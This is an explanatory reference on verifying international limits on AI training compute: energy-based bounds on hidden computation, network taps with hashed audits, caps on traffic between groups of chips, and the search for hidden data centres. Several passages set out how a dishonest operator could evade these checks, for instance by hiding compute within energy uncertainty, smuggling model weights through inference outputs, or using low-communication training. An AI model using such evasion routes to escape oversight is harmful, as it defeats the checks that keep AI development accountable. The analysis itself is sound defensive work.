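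The errors arise because an operation doesn't use a fixed amount of energy. The amount depends on the number format (how many bits the chip uses for each number), the values in the data, how far the data has to travel, and the chip's voltage. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) wrote new software for a large matrix multiplication on Nvidia's B200 that used 5.6% less energy than the best version in Nvidia's library, mostly because it moved less data. They could also predict the chip's energy use with an average error of 0.69%, but only after counting how many events of each kind occurred inside it.

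A verifier has to infer the number of operations from the energy used. Suppose a chip's arithmetic used 100 joules. If each operation used 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), the chip did 5 × 10¹³ operations, and if each used 1 picojoule, it did twice as many. The meter reading is the same in both cases.

### Deriving the bound

Kimpson, Baker and Graham, who also wrote the study of data-centre meters, calculate how much this uncertainty could conceal in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. They define β as the largest amount of hidden computation that an energy reading can't exclude, as a fraction of what the machine could do at peak speed. The starting point is

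energy = cost per operation × number of operations + overhead

where overhead is the energy that goes on everything except computation, such as cooling and idling.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for an A100 |
|---|---|---|
| C_dec | Operations in the declared work | h × C_max |
| C_max | Operations possible in the period at peak speed, in the declared number format | 3.12 × 10¹⁴ per second |
| h | Share of capacity the declared work uses, C_dec ÷ C_max | 0.5 in the example below |
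| r_lo, r_hi | Lowest and highest energy cost of a declared operation | 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules |
| r_cov | Lowest energy cost of a hidden operation | 0.51 picojoules |
| ΔE₀ | Difference between the highest and lowest possible overhead | 41.2 joules per second |
| γ | Peak speed in the hidden work's number format ÷ peak speed in the declared format | 2 |

Honest declared work could use as much as r_hi × C_dec plus the highest overhead, so the verifier has no grounds to object to any reading up to that total. But the same work might really have used only r_lo × C_dec plus the lowest overhead. The difference is energy that the verifier can't attribute to anything:

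(r_hi − r_lo) × C_dec + ΔE₀

Dividing this by r_cov gives the largest number of hidden operations it could have paid for. Dividing again by C_max turns that number into a share of capacity:

energy cap = h(r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov + ΔE₀/(r_cov·C_max)

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a share *h* of the period, which leaves 1 − h. The chip may run γ times as fast in the hidden work's number format, so

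capacity cap = γ(1 − h)

The hidden work has to fit under both caps, so β is the smaller of the two.

For example, take a chip whose declared work uses half its capacity (h = 0.5) in a 16-bit format, and suppose that hidden work could use an 8-bit format, which an A100 processes twice as fast (γ = 2). Over one second,

- energy cap = 0.5 × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 41.2/(0.51 × 10⁻¹² × 3.12 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.07 + 0.26 = 1.33
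- capacity cap = 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1

The smaller is 1, so β = 1. The verifier knows the declared work used half the chip's capacity, but can't rule out hidden work equal to everything the chip could have done in the declared format. β can also exceed 1, because C_max counts operations in the slower format.

More declared work makes hidden work harder to detect, because the exact use of more energy is uncertain, but it also leaves less time for hidden work. With these values, β peaks at 1.16 when h = 0.42 and falls to 0.2 when h = 0.9. Unfortunately for the verifier, ordinary training is close to the peak. At the 40% utilisation assumed throughout this reference, β would be 1.11.

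### Measurements on the A100

To find these values, Kimpson, Baker and Graham ran the same matrix multiplication on an A100 in 60 ways, varying the number format, the data values and whether the data fitted in the chip's fast memory. The number format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, the data values by 1.88, and the location of the data by only 1.04. Across all 60 combinations, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules. The much narrower range in the table applies only if the verifier has confirmed that the declared work ran in a 16-bit format, so a meter alone cannot establish even the figure of 1.16.

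Other experiments support the finding about data values. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Bhalachandra and colleagues, in which an A100 drew 67% more power and ran about 4% slower when multiplying random numbers than when multiplying constant ones. That is 1.74 times as much energy per operation, close to the factor of 1.88. A 2024 study by Gregersen and colleagues found power changes of up to nearly 40% on the A100, and repeated some of the tests on the H100 and two other chips.

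The figure of 1.16 is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work each take the value that most helps a dishonest operator, and possibly no real run can combine all three. Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore looked for a level of hidden work that a chip could actually reach. They ran pairs of ten-second tests with the same declared work and almost the same total energy, but one test in each pair also included undeclared computation. The largest amount that would have passed the energy check was 0.41 of capacity. The declared work in that test used about 22% of capacity, for which the formula gives a maximum of 0.72. The true worst case for this chip, with the number format confirmed, is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

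The 0.41 result shows that the meter can miss a large number of operations, but leaves open whether that many useful training operations could be hidden. The undeclared operations in the test used about 0.54 picojoules each, while operations in a layer of a real language model used at least 2.5 picojoules each in another of their experiments. At 2.5 picojoules per operation, the same energy would have been enough for only about 0.09 of capacity.

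### What lowers the bound

Extra information can reduce β a great deal. Each row below keeps everything from the rows above it.

| What the verifier adds | What this requires | β |
|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | A check that the declared work ran in that format | 1.16 |
| The chip's clock speed and the location of its data | Locked clocks, trustworthy readings from the chip, or an outside sensor | No figure |
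| The energy cost of the declared work | Access to the code and data, and similar chips on which to repeat the work | 0.34 |
| A higher minimum cost for hidden operations | An assumption about what the hidden work is | 0.071 |
| A narrower range for overhead | An assumption that the chip was active throughout | 0.059 |

By repeating the declared work on a trusted cluster, the verifier can measure its energy use instead of allowing for the whole range of possible values. Some uncertainty remains because no two chips use exactly the same energy. Measurements across four A100s agreed to within 2 to 3%, which would put β at 0.29 to 0.32. The 0.34 in the table allows for a slightly larger difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation. With a difference of 0.2 picojoules, which might be typical of chips from different manufacturers, β would be about 0.54. A government that insisted on using its own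 country's chips for the check would therefore get a weaker result.

Reducing β to 0.34 also depends on knowing the clock speed. A chip needs a higher voltage to run faster, which makes each operation use more energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham estimate that this could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. If the verifier repeats the work at one speed and the operator ran it at another, the comparison is unreliable and β stays at about 1. Kimpson, Baker and Graham describe three possible solutions: the chip could report its clock speed in a form the verifier can trust, the site could lock its clocks, or an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock signal. None is ready to deploy, so for now repeating the declared work would add very little to what the verifier learns from a meter.

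The next reduction, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes entirely from assuming that each hidden operation uses more energy. The earlier minimum of 0.51 picojoules per operation came from multiplying zeros, which achieves nothing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham replaced it with 2.53 picojoules, the low end of their measurements on a layer of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, as it processed real text in a mostly 8-bit format. Each unexplained joule can then power about a fifth as many hidden operations. This is a sensible way to exclude worthless computation, but the measurements cover only two configurations of one layer, and neither is a training step. The paper doesn't claim that all useful computation needs this much energy.

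We could instead assume that hidden training would use a 16-bit format, because training a frontier model in 8-bit integers isn't a practical way to get the capability an operator would want. Under that assumption, β is 0.66 if the verifier has the meter and the declared format, or 0.23 if it can also repeat the declared work at a known clock speed. These figures are an alternative to the last two rows of the table and can't be combined with them.

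The final row excludes the lowest overhead reading because it came from a cold chip with no program loaded, and a chip running declared work can't be in that state. About 70% of the remaining 0.059 still comes from uncertainty about overhead. Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculate that a trusted on-site sensor that measured overhead directly would reduce β to 0.030.

### What β means for a threshold

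The table applies the A100 results to a site with 10,000 H100s, assuming they hold for that chip. At peak speed, the site could perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a 30-day month. β is a share of this peak capacity, not of the 10²⁵ operations the site would perform at 40% utilisation.

| β | Hidden operations the reading allows in a month | Excludes a run of 10²⁴? | Excludes a run of 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
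| 1.16 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | No | No |
| 0.41 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | No | No |
| 0.34 | 8.8 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes |
| 0.059 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes |
| 0.030 | 7.8 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes |

A β of 0.41 leaves room for one hidden run of 10²⁵ operations a month, or ten runs of 10²⁴. At 0.059, the verifier can rule out a run of 10²⁵ but not one of 10²⁴, even with every addition in the earlier table. The verifier could rule out a run of 10²⁴ only by also measuring overhead directly, and then only for a single month.

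The longer a site is watched, the more computation could be hidden there, because the uncertainty about how much energy each operation used doesn't average out over time as a meter's random errors do. Over a year, a β of 0.059 would allow 1.9 × 10²⁵ hidden operations at this site, nearly twice the higher threshold. A verifier would have to carry the uncertainty forward from month to month, just as it would with unexplained chip-hours.

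Smaller or slower sites are easier to check. With a β of 0.059, a verifier could exclude a run of 10²⁴ operations in a month at a site with up to about 6,500 H100s. If the 10,000 chips were A100s, the operator could hide up to 4.8 × 10²³ operations a month, or just under 10²⁴ in two months. But at a site with 100,000 H100s, β would have to be below 0.004 to exclude a run of 10²⁴ operations in a month, and below 0.04 to exclude one of 10²⁵. Baker and colleagues expect sensors outside the chip to be most useful where an agreement can tolerate a small share of undeclared computation. They think this would probably be in the agreement's early years, before chips become more plentiful and developers need less computation to reach a given capability.

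### What the bound assumes

These figures assume that nobody has tampered with the meter and that the declared work ran. If the operator invented part of its declaration, the energy set aside for that work could have gone to anything. A power reading can't detect this, so the verifier has to check the declared work another way, such as by repeating segments of it.

The measurements also came from a sensor inside the chip, which a verifier couldn't trust in an adversarial setting. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for that sensor's energy counter on the A100, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham used a 5% tolerance from much older chips. An external meter would have its own errors and also record power lost in conversion and energy used for cooling, both of which would raise β. The probe in Kimpson's experiment couldn't serve as that meter because it measures current, not power.

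Even the "worst case" of 1.16 could be too low. The computing centre that hosted the experiments didn't let the researchers control the clock speed, which stayed within 3% of its middle value while they measured the energy used by declared work. An operator chooses its own clock speeds, which could widen the range of energy use and raise β.

Nobody has tested the bound on a cluster. Multiplying the result for one chip by 10,000 gives only a sense of scale, because chips in a data centre do different amounts of declared work while sharing power supplies and cooling. The amount that could be hidden depends on how the operator distributes the declared work among them, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham leave open how to calculate a precise bound for a whole site. The building-level study by Kimpson and colleagues didn't test such a bound, since it used simulated power and checked whether training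 was present, not how much there was.

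## Recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster

A power meter can suggest that chips did more work than their operator declared, but it can't identify that work. The data passing through a cluster's external cables is more informative because it includes the requests and training data sent in and the replies and finished models sent out. A secret training run is also of little use to the operator if its results can't leave the building.

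A network tap copies the data passing through a cable without interrupting it. Stock exchanges already use taps. Deutsche Börse, for example, has 60 in Frankfurt that record and time its network traffic for legal audits. A verifier could put taps on every cable into an AI cluster and expect the operator to explain all the data they copy.

### From the cable to the audit

No operator would give a rival a copy of all its traffic, which includes model weights and customers' conversations. Naci Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore separates collecting the evidence from examining it.

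1. Guards and inspectors make sure that the tapped cables are the cluster's only connection to the outside.
2. The tap copies everything that crosses them and computes a hash for each group of packets, the small bundles in which networks send data.
3. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator receives the same signal, recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, and so confirms that no secrets went with them.
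4. Both sides note when each hash arrives. Other designs have the tap add a timestamp, but a timestamp could itself carry hidden information.
5. The operator stores the original data and writes a manifest listing which hashes belong to which piece of work.
6. Later, the verifier names some random intervals. The operator loads the matching data into a sealed audit environment, which resembles a trusted cluster but sits inside the data centre.
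7. The audit computers check the data against the hashes, repeat the declared work and test whether it obeyed the rules. They release only a short verdict.

The hashes prevent the operator from rewriting the record afterwards. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so an operator that cheats today has to guess what auditors will be able to detect in a few years.

### One inference request

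Suppose a chatbot sends one customer a reply of 120 tokens and the next customer a reply of 70, with each token in its own packet. If the tap makes one hash for every 150 packets, the first hash covers all of the first reply and 30 tokens of the second. The remaining 40 tokens go into the next hash.

If the verifier picks the first hash, the operator has to supply both customers' prompts and replies. The audit computers run the declared model on the prompts, rebuild the 150 packets, and compare their hash with the one from the tap.

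Getting identical replies requires knowing the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the operator split the model across chips, and how many requests the chips processed together at each step. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment, so the operator has to log it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can reproduce the chips' rounding exactly.

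An operator that can't produce data matching a hash fails the audit outright. If the data match but repeating the work gives a different reply, the declaration may be false or the equipment faulty, and the two sides have to investigate. If the audit computers' results differ from one another, they release no verdict, and the discrepancy prompts an investigation.

The two sides also have to agree on how much traffic each hash covers. Hashing every packet separately would create too many hashes to store easily, while a single hash for a month's traffic would force the auditors to repeat a month's work. Hashing only a few packets at a time also endangers privacy, because a verifier could guess short messages, hash the guesses and compare them with the recorded hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that one specialised chip could recover any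 meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets at a time would solve this privacy problem.

### One training job

A training job uses several kinds of cable, and a tap on each kind records different evidence. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates the cost of tapping each kind as a share of the data centre's total cost.

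| Position of the tap | What crosses it during training | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Between the data centre and the outside (the edge) | Training scripts, instructions and results | About 0.01% or less |
| Between the chips and storage | Training data, loaded weights and saved checkpoints | 0.3 to 0.5% |
| Between groups of chips | Gradients (the weight adjustments each group has computed) and other intermediate results | 0.2 to 1.5% |

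The job begins when an engineer's script enters the cluster through the edge. The chips read batches of data from storage and periodically save checkpoints, and the storage tap hashes both. Months later, the audit computers can repeat a segment of the run, as they would to check a training transcript.

The operator no longer decides what goes into the record. An undeclared run would also read data and save checkpoints, and the operator would have to explain the resulting hashes.

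Taps on a cluster's edge are cheap because little data crosses it. Cankaya calculates that a unit of 256 H100s serving a chatbot sends out about 0.8 gigabits per second, which an ordinary network card can handle. Even with 100 times the expected traffic, the equipment for a site with 200,000 chips would cost about $885,000. Nobody has established what other traffic crosses a real data centre's edge. If it exceeds 100 times the chatbot traffic, the estimate is too low.

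Training is harder to cover than inference. For inference, the monitored group can be as small as a few hundred chips, so the heavy traffic among them does not have to pass through a tap. A training run needs either a boundary around the whole cluster or taps inside it, where there is too much traffic to store. Cankaya expects that verifiers could only sample the traffic between chips at random.

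The taps also miss some of that traffic. Optical splitters work on glass fibre, but Nvidia connects the 72 chips in its large racks with copper. Google links more than 9,000 chips in a single group, enough to complete a frontier training run without any data crossing a tap between groups. The verifier would then depend on the storage and edge taps. Cankaya recommends starting with a demonstration on inference alone.

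### A tap that neither side has to take on trust

The operator will worry that a tap supplied by the verifier leaks secrets, and the verifier will worry that one supplied by the operator leaves data out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Cankaya and four co-authors published in June 2026, describes a gateway device for the cluster's edge that addresses both worries.

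The main component is the passive optical splitter, made by fusing glass fibres so that light entering one fibre continues down two. A splitter has no electronics, and either side can check it under a microscope. With splitters on the outputs of the other side's processors, each side can watch what those processors send but can't interfere with it.

The operator might also hide messages in the traffic. Packets contain administrative fields that the sender can fill with almost any number, so the gateway overwrites those fields with random numbers. Whoever chose the random numbers could also use them to send messages, so the two sides generate them together. Each side picks a number and sends the other a hash of it, so that neither can change its number after seeing the other's. Once both have the hashes, they reveal the numbers, and the gateway combines them. The gateway also sends packets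 on a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals very little.

Nobody has built the gateway in hardware. The team's Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. They argue that existing parts are fast enough. For instance, circuits that hash about 410 gigabits per second would fit in roughly 13% of a programmable chip costing around $4,000. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

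Storage is the largest expense they estimate. For 100,000 chips serving a chatbot at full capacity,

100,000 chips × 2,000 tokens per second × 200 bytes = 40 gigabytes per second

or about 1.26 million terabytes a year. That would fill 45,000 hard disks of 28 terabytes, at a total cost of about €22.5 million. The authors put this below 1% of the cost of such a data centre. They also chose the assumptions to give a high figure, since most of the 200 bytes are labels that software could regenerate.

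Auditors can limit their work by checking a random sample of records, as they can with training transcripts. If one record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,200 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however large the site is. If only one in 10,000 is false, the chance drops to 27%.

The design leaves others to work out how to repeat the work exactly, whether honestly declared work is legal, and how to stop data leaving by a route other than the tapped cables. A tap at the edge also can't prevent secret training inside the cluster, although it makes the results harder to take out.

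For now, even that obstacle is incomplete. When auditors repeat inference, they have to tolerate small numerical differences, which a dishonest operator could use to hide about 0.1 bits per token. At a site with 200,000 chips, this could add up to 40 megabits per second in the worst case, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Repeating the inference more exactly would reduce the amount that could be hidden. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a related system that measures this amount directly. The better a permitted computation predicts each output token, the less hidden information the token can carry.

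### An operator that can't afford to be caught

Small leaks and imperfect checks are tolerable only if the operator fears detection. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* assumes a "covert adversary", a term from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Such an operator may be a state with the best hackers in the world, but it wants to appear compliant. It will obey the rules if

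chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating

A covert attacker has to succeed every time, while one that doesn't care about discovery can keep trying until something works. If each violation had a 5% chance of exposure, independently of the others, 50 violations would have a 92% chance of exposing the operator at least once. The verifier can therefore rely on several imperfect checks instead of one perfect one. According to the overview, however, the operator could practise in secret on a copy of the equipment and then attempt only what had worked reliably.

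The argument also depends on verifiers being able to tell what caused an alarm. A mismatched hash could come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a procedure for attributing each alarm to error or malice, but doesn't specify one. Readers of the draft objected that frequent false alarms would teach verifiers to ignore real ones. This problem is serious when AI systems judge whether chatbot replies served a banned purpose, since those judgements will often be debatable. It matters less for missing data, because an operator either has the data behind a hash or doesn't.

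### Separate computers for each side

Some other proposals depend on hardware that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues, for example, combine special-purpose verification devices with a mutually verified data centre. Cankaya thinks researchers should give very low priority to building advanced chips that two rival states could both trust. Saboteurs can alter a chip by changing the trace chemicals in its silicon, without adding circuits that an inspector could find. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would accept, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

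*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes an audit environment with at least three small clusters from different suppliers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three receive the same data, and a verdict leaves the environment only if they agree. Sabotage would have to affect all of them in the same way to produce a false verdict.

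Repeating AI work takes fast chips, which are too complicated to secure fully, so each side pairs them with a very simple computer that it trusts. The simple computer sends the fast chips the inputs but not the operator's claimed answer, then compares their answer with the claimed one. A compromised chip can't just return the claimed answer, because it never receives it.

Cankaya wants operators to be able to install the system within weeks or months. It should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each, that means less than $30 million, and ideally less than $3 million.

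Avoiding shared chips requires a guarded building. Somebody has to watch who enters and which devices they touch, protect the taps' wiring, and monitor the servers for suspicious radio or sound signals. Inspectors also have to examine random samples of the optical parts. The overview assumes that seals and other tamper-evident features won't be enough against a state for the foreseeable future.

When training spans several data centres, the links between them carry enormous amounts of data and are difficult to guard. Cankaya suggests sampling those links at random, and expects ever larger data centres to make such training unnecessary. But Google and OpenAI have already trained across sites, so a verifier can't assume that training will stay within one data centre.

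One reader raised the more basic objection that even if neither side has to trust the other's chips, both have to trust the system that tracks them, because a government working with its domestic companies could build data centres that the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed that this is a very important problem but said it is a separate, upstream one whose solutions depend more on politics than technology. That is a reasonable way to divide up the research, but for a government deciding whether to sign an agreement, the usefulness of taps depends on how confident it is that they cover most of the other side's chips.

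### Limiting traffic instead of recording it

A simpler option is to restrict how much data groups of chips can exchange. In training, the groups must constantly exchange gradients, but copies of a model that serve customers don't have to exchange data with one another.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the gradients for one step come to 1.34 × 10¹² bytes. Each group of chips has to send and receive that much, and a step takes about ten seconds:

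training: 2 × 1.34 × 10¹² ÷ 10 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second

For inference, they assume a group of 72 chips that each process 10,000 tokens a second, at two bytes per token:

inference: 72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second

Training therefore needs nearly 200,000 times as much traffic. With a cap of one megabyte per second, a single exchange of gradients would take 31 days, and 1,000 steps would take 85 years. The busy inference group in the example would need a slightly higher cap, but even at ten megabytes per second, 1,000 training steps would take more than eight years.

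Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on four A100s in two servers. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation peaked at around 700 kilobytes per second, and video generation stayed below one megabyte per second. Loading a model at the start exceeded the limit, so a real system would need to make an exception for loading.

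Low-communication training reduces this margin. In DiLoCo, the best-known method, each group trains on its own for many steps before the groups combine their changes. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin had the servers exchange results only every 500 steps, total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still flagged the run, because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second.

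In the DeepSeek example, exchanging gradients every 500 steps would lower the average data rate to about 540 megabytes per second. A cap of one megabyte per second would still make training impractically slow, but the run would need 540 times the allowed rate instead of 270,000 times. Other methods may reduce communication further, so a cap that works today could fail after a few years of research.

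A cap also doesn't limit training within a single group. In a year, 72 H100s would perform just under 10²⁴ operations, and a rack of 72 newer chips could exceed that. Caps are therefore better suited to thresholds of 10²⁵ and above.

| | Recording traffic | Capping traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on a violation | May expose it afterwards | Slows it while it is happening |
| What the verifier learns | Whether sampled work matches the declaration | How much data moved |
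| Can it identify the model? | Yes, if auditors can repeat the work | No |
| Risk to secrets | Real data enter the audit environment | Very low |
| What researchers have tested | A simulation of the gateway | Monitoring software on four chips |

The prototype cap is easy to install but offers little protection against a dishonest operator. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable", because the operator controls both the software and the machines it runs on. A treaty would need a separate device on each cable, with guards to protect it.

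Reinforcement learning may be the greatest difficulty. Most of the work consists of generating text, which a cap has to permit. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that caps alone might hardly slow training at all, and that the inference checks prototyped so far would probably fail too. It considers any one of these measures strong enough to cause a substantial delay with current algorithms:

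- checks that account for more than 95% of the chips' computation
- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes
- repeating inference so exactly that less than 0.01% of the output could carry anything undeclared

None of these measures is ready. The fingerprinting design's 0.1 bits per token is about 0.5% of the maximum a token could carry, so repetition would have to become about 50 times more exact. Cankaya's overview estimates that wiping the memory of a group of chips and confirming the result would take tens of minutes, and wiping its disks would take hours, so neither can yet be done every few minutes. In a later note, the essay's author was more hopeful and expected working prototypes of some of the measures within months.

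Researchers also disagree about whether training will always need more communication than inference. The essay's author sees no fundamental reason why it should. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that inference naturally divides into isolated parts but frontier training can't be divided this way, and that no data centre could pass the paper's proposed tests during a frontier run, even with algorithms designed to evade them. If that is right, a verifier could test directly for isolation, and better low-communication methods would be less of a threat.

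The essay's pessimism about reinforcement learning also depends on the assumption that the operator has about 5% of its computing power at sites the verifier doesn't know about, and that those chips work together with the monitored ones. Hidden data centres would then escape the taps and caps and also make it easier to misuse the chips at declared sites.

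## What workload checks save and what they demand in facility monitoring

Taps, meters and trusted clusters work only in buildings that the verifier knows about and can enter. Whether they make data centres easier to monitor depends on the kind of monitoring, since a verifier has three separate tasks:

- remote assessment, which means judging a declared site from outside, for instance by estimating from satellite images and electricity records how many chips it holds and whether they are running
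- on-site monitoring inside a declared site
- outside search for hidden sites

The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles relied partly on remote assessment. According to Scher and colleagues, inspectors at former missile plants could weigh departing vehicles and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the vehicles or the plant. These checks were useful because a missile is large and has to leave through a gate. Inspectors outside a data centre could get some clues from power, heat and network traffic, but Scher and colleagues think inspectors would probably have to go inside to be reasonably sure that no prohibited training was under way.

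### What each check changes

Workload checks would probably reduce remote assessment, increase on-site monitoring and leave outside search unchanged. The table lists what each check needs or saves.

| Workload check | Remote assessment | On-site monitoring | Outside search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company records | Replace estimates of the number of chips | Need visits to count chips, read logs and interview staff | May help, if invoices or employees point to another site |
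| Chip logs | Replace guesses about what the chips run | Need inspections of randomly chosen chips, perhaps at a neutral site | No help, because nobody can sample an unregistered chip |
| Re-execution | Little effect | Needs a trusted cluster and secure access to the operator's data | No help |
| Telemetry and current probes | Replace guesses about whether chips are training | Need protected sensors, witnessed recordings of declared work, and visits after alarms | No help |
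| Power accounting | Replaces outside estimates of power use | Needs meters, and searches for hidden cables and generators | No help |
| Network taps and traffic caps | Replace outside estimates of traffic | Need guards, control of every cable and, for taps, an audit environment | Make it harder for hidden chips to work with declared ones, but don't find them |

Workload checks save only a little work in remote assessment, because they replace efforts to find out how chips are used, and from outside a verifier can only estimate a site's capacity. Some remote assessment is still worth doing, because a satellite image of a new wing or power line is evidence that the operator didn't supply.

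Workload checks require much more on-site monitoring. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping errors fairly small could take a sensor or network tap for every AI chip, which means making and installing millions of devices. A site with 10,000 H100s in eight-chip servers could instead use 1,250 meters, one per server, but the measurements would be less precise. Equipment can replace some inspectors. The IAEA, for example, monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities and, according to Scher and colleagues, has over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals in place.

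Chip logs could eventually reverse this growth, since a verifier that trusted them would need fewer people on site. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developing chip security good enough to use against a state that fears being caught would take two to five years. More than a year later, they knew of no significant progress.

Even with workload checks, verifiers still need to search outside declared sites, with two partial exceptions. First, inspectors already inside a declared site can look for a second cluster hidden in the same building. Baker and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA, which checks a facility's design and visits during construction to make sure there are no secret rooms. Second, a chip could slow itself down unless the verifier regularly confirms that it is complying. Such a chip would soon be useless at a hidden site, but only if the operator can't disable the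 feature, and chips without it would be unaffected. The feature would also let the verifier cripple a rival's computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of it.

### The route least likely to be caught

Baker and colleagues reason that an operator that wants to cheat takes the route where detection is weakest. If so, better checks at declared sites can make it more important to search outside them.

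Suppose a verifier has a 50% chance of detecting prohibited training at a declared site and a 30% chance at a hidden one. It then installs taps and meters, which raise the chance at declared sites to 95%. How much this helps depends on the operator's options.

| Operator | Chance of detection before | Chance of detection after |
|---|---|---|
| Can use either kind of site | 30% | 30% |
| Has no hidden site | 50% | 95% |
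| Needs both kinds of site for the same run | 65% | 96.5% |

The last row assumes that the two chances are independent, so before the improvement the operator escapes with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The improvement helped a lot against an ordinary company with no secret data centre, and against an operator with too few hidden chips to finish the run on those alone. It did not help against a state with a large enough hidden site.

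Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning ignores cost. An operator already owns its declared site, but it has to build a hidden one. Suppose it values an undetected violation at 150 and expects to lose 100 if caught, in any unit:

- declared site, 50% detection: 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 100 = 25
- declared site, 95% detection: 0.05 × 150 − 0.95 × 100 = −87.5
- hidden site, 30% detection: 0.7 × 150 − 0.3 × 100 = 75, minus the cost of the site

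If the hidden site costs 60, using it is worth 15. Before the improvement, the operator would cheat at its declared site and face a 50% chance of detection. Afterwards, the operator would move to the hidden site, where the chance is 30%, so the better check makes the violation less likely to be caught. If the hidden site costs 90, using it is never worthwhile, and the same improvement stops the violation.

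Moving a run to a hidden site can also slow it down. A declared site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days, while a hidden one with 1,000 would need about 290 days. The extra months give informants and intelligence agencies more time to detect the run, so the chance that they do might rise above 30%.

Baker and colleagues also warn that an operator could combine violations, each too small to count as a breach, across declared and hidden sites. They suggest a safety margin, such as setting the limit for each kind of site at half the overall limit.

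### Starving hidden sites of chips

A supporter of strict chip registries might reply that hidden sites don't matter much if nobody can get chips to put in them. For new chips, this is a good argument. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They also think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, the verifier would need to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

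The difficulty lies with chips that already exist. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more tracing would still leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. If 1% of those chips were in one hidden building and were as fast as H100s, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in three days.

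Knowing a chip's owner also doesn't reveal which building it is in. The facilities Epoch AI has mapped hold only 15% of the chips, about 3 million. An intelligence agency could surely locate more, since Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites.

Hidden chips wear out, and a tight registry would make them hard to replace. But if the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a hidden site would have to lose two-thirds of its computing power every year to avoid getting closer to that capability. The registry would also have to cover every manufacturer. A hidden Chinese site could get chips from a Chinese factory, so foreign inspectors would need access to that factory. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would halt production at any plant where the parties can't track the output.

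A tight registry therefore makes a hidden site more expensive, and in the example above the added expense could be enough to deter the operator. A registry works better over several years than in the first few months, and better for a high threshold than for a low one.

### How small a site can be and still be found

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as thresholds fall, the search for hidden sites will fail first, because small data centres look like other buildings. The table gives their estimates and the time each site would need to reach 10²⁴ operations at 40% utilisation.

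| H100s | Power | What distinguishes the building | Data centres worldwide above this power | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers, which are unusual on a building of this size | 335 to 1,325 | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Very little, since hospitals and hotels use similar chillers | No estimate | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing, since the equipment fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 | 290 days |

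A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower, so having one makes such a site conspicuous, at least if the operator hasn't tried to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size.

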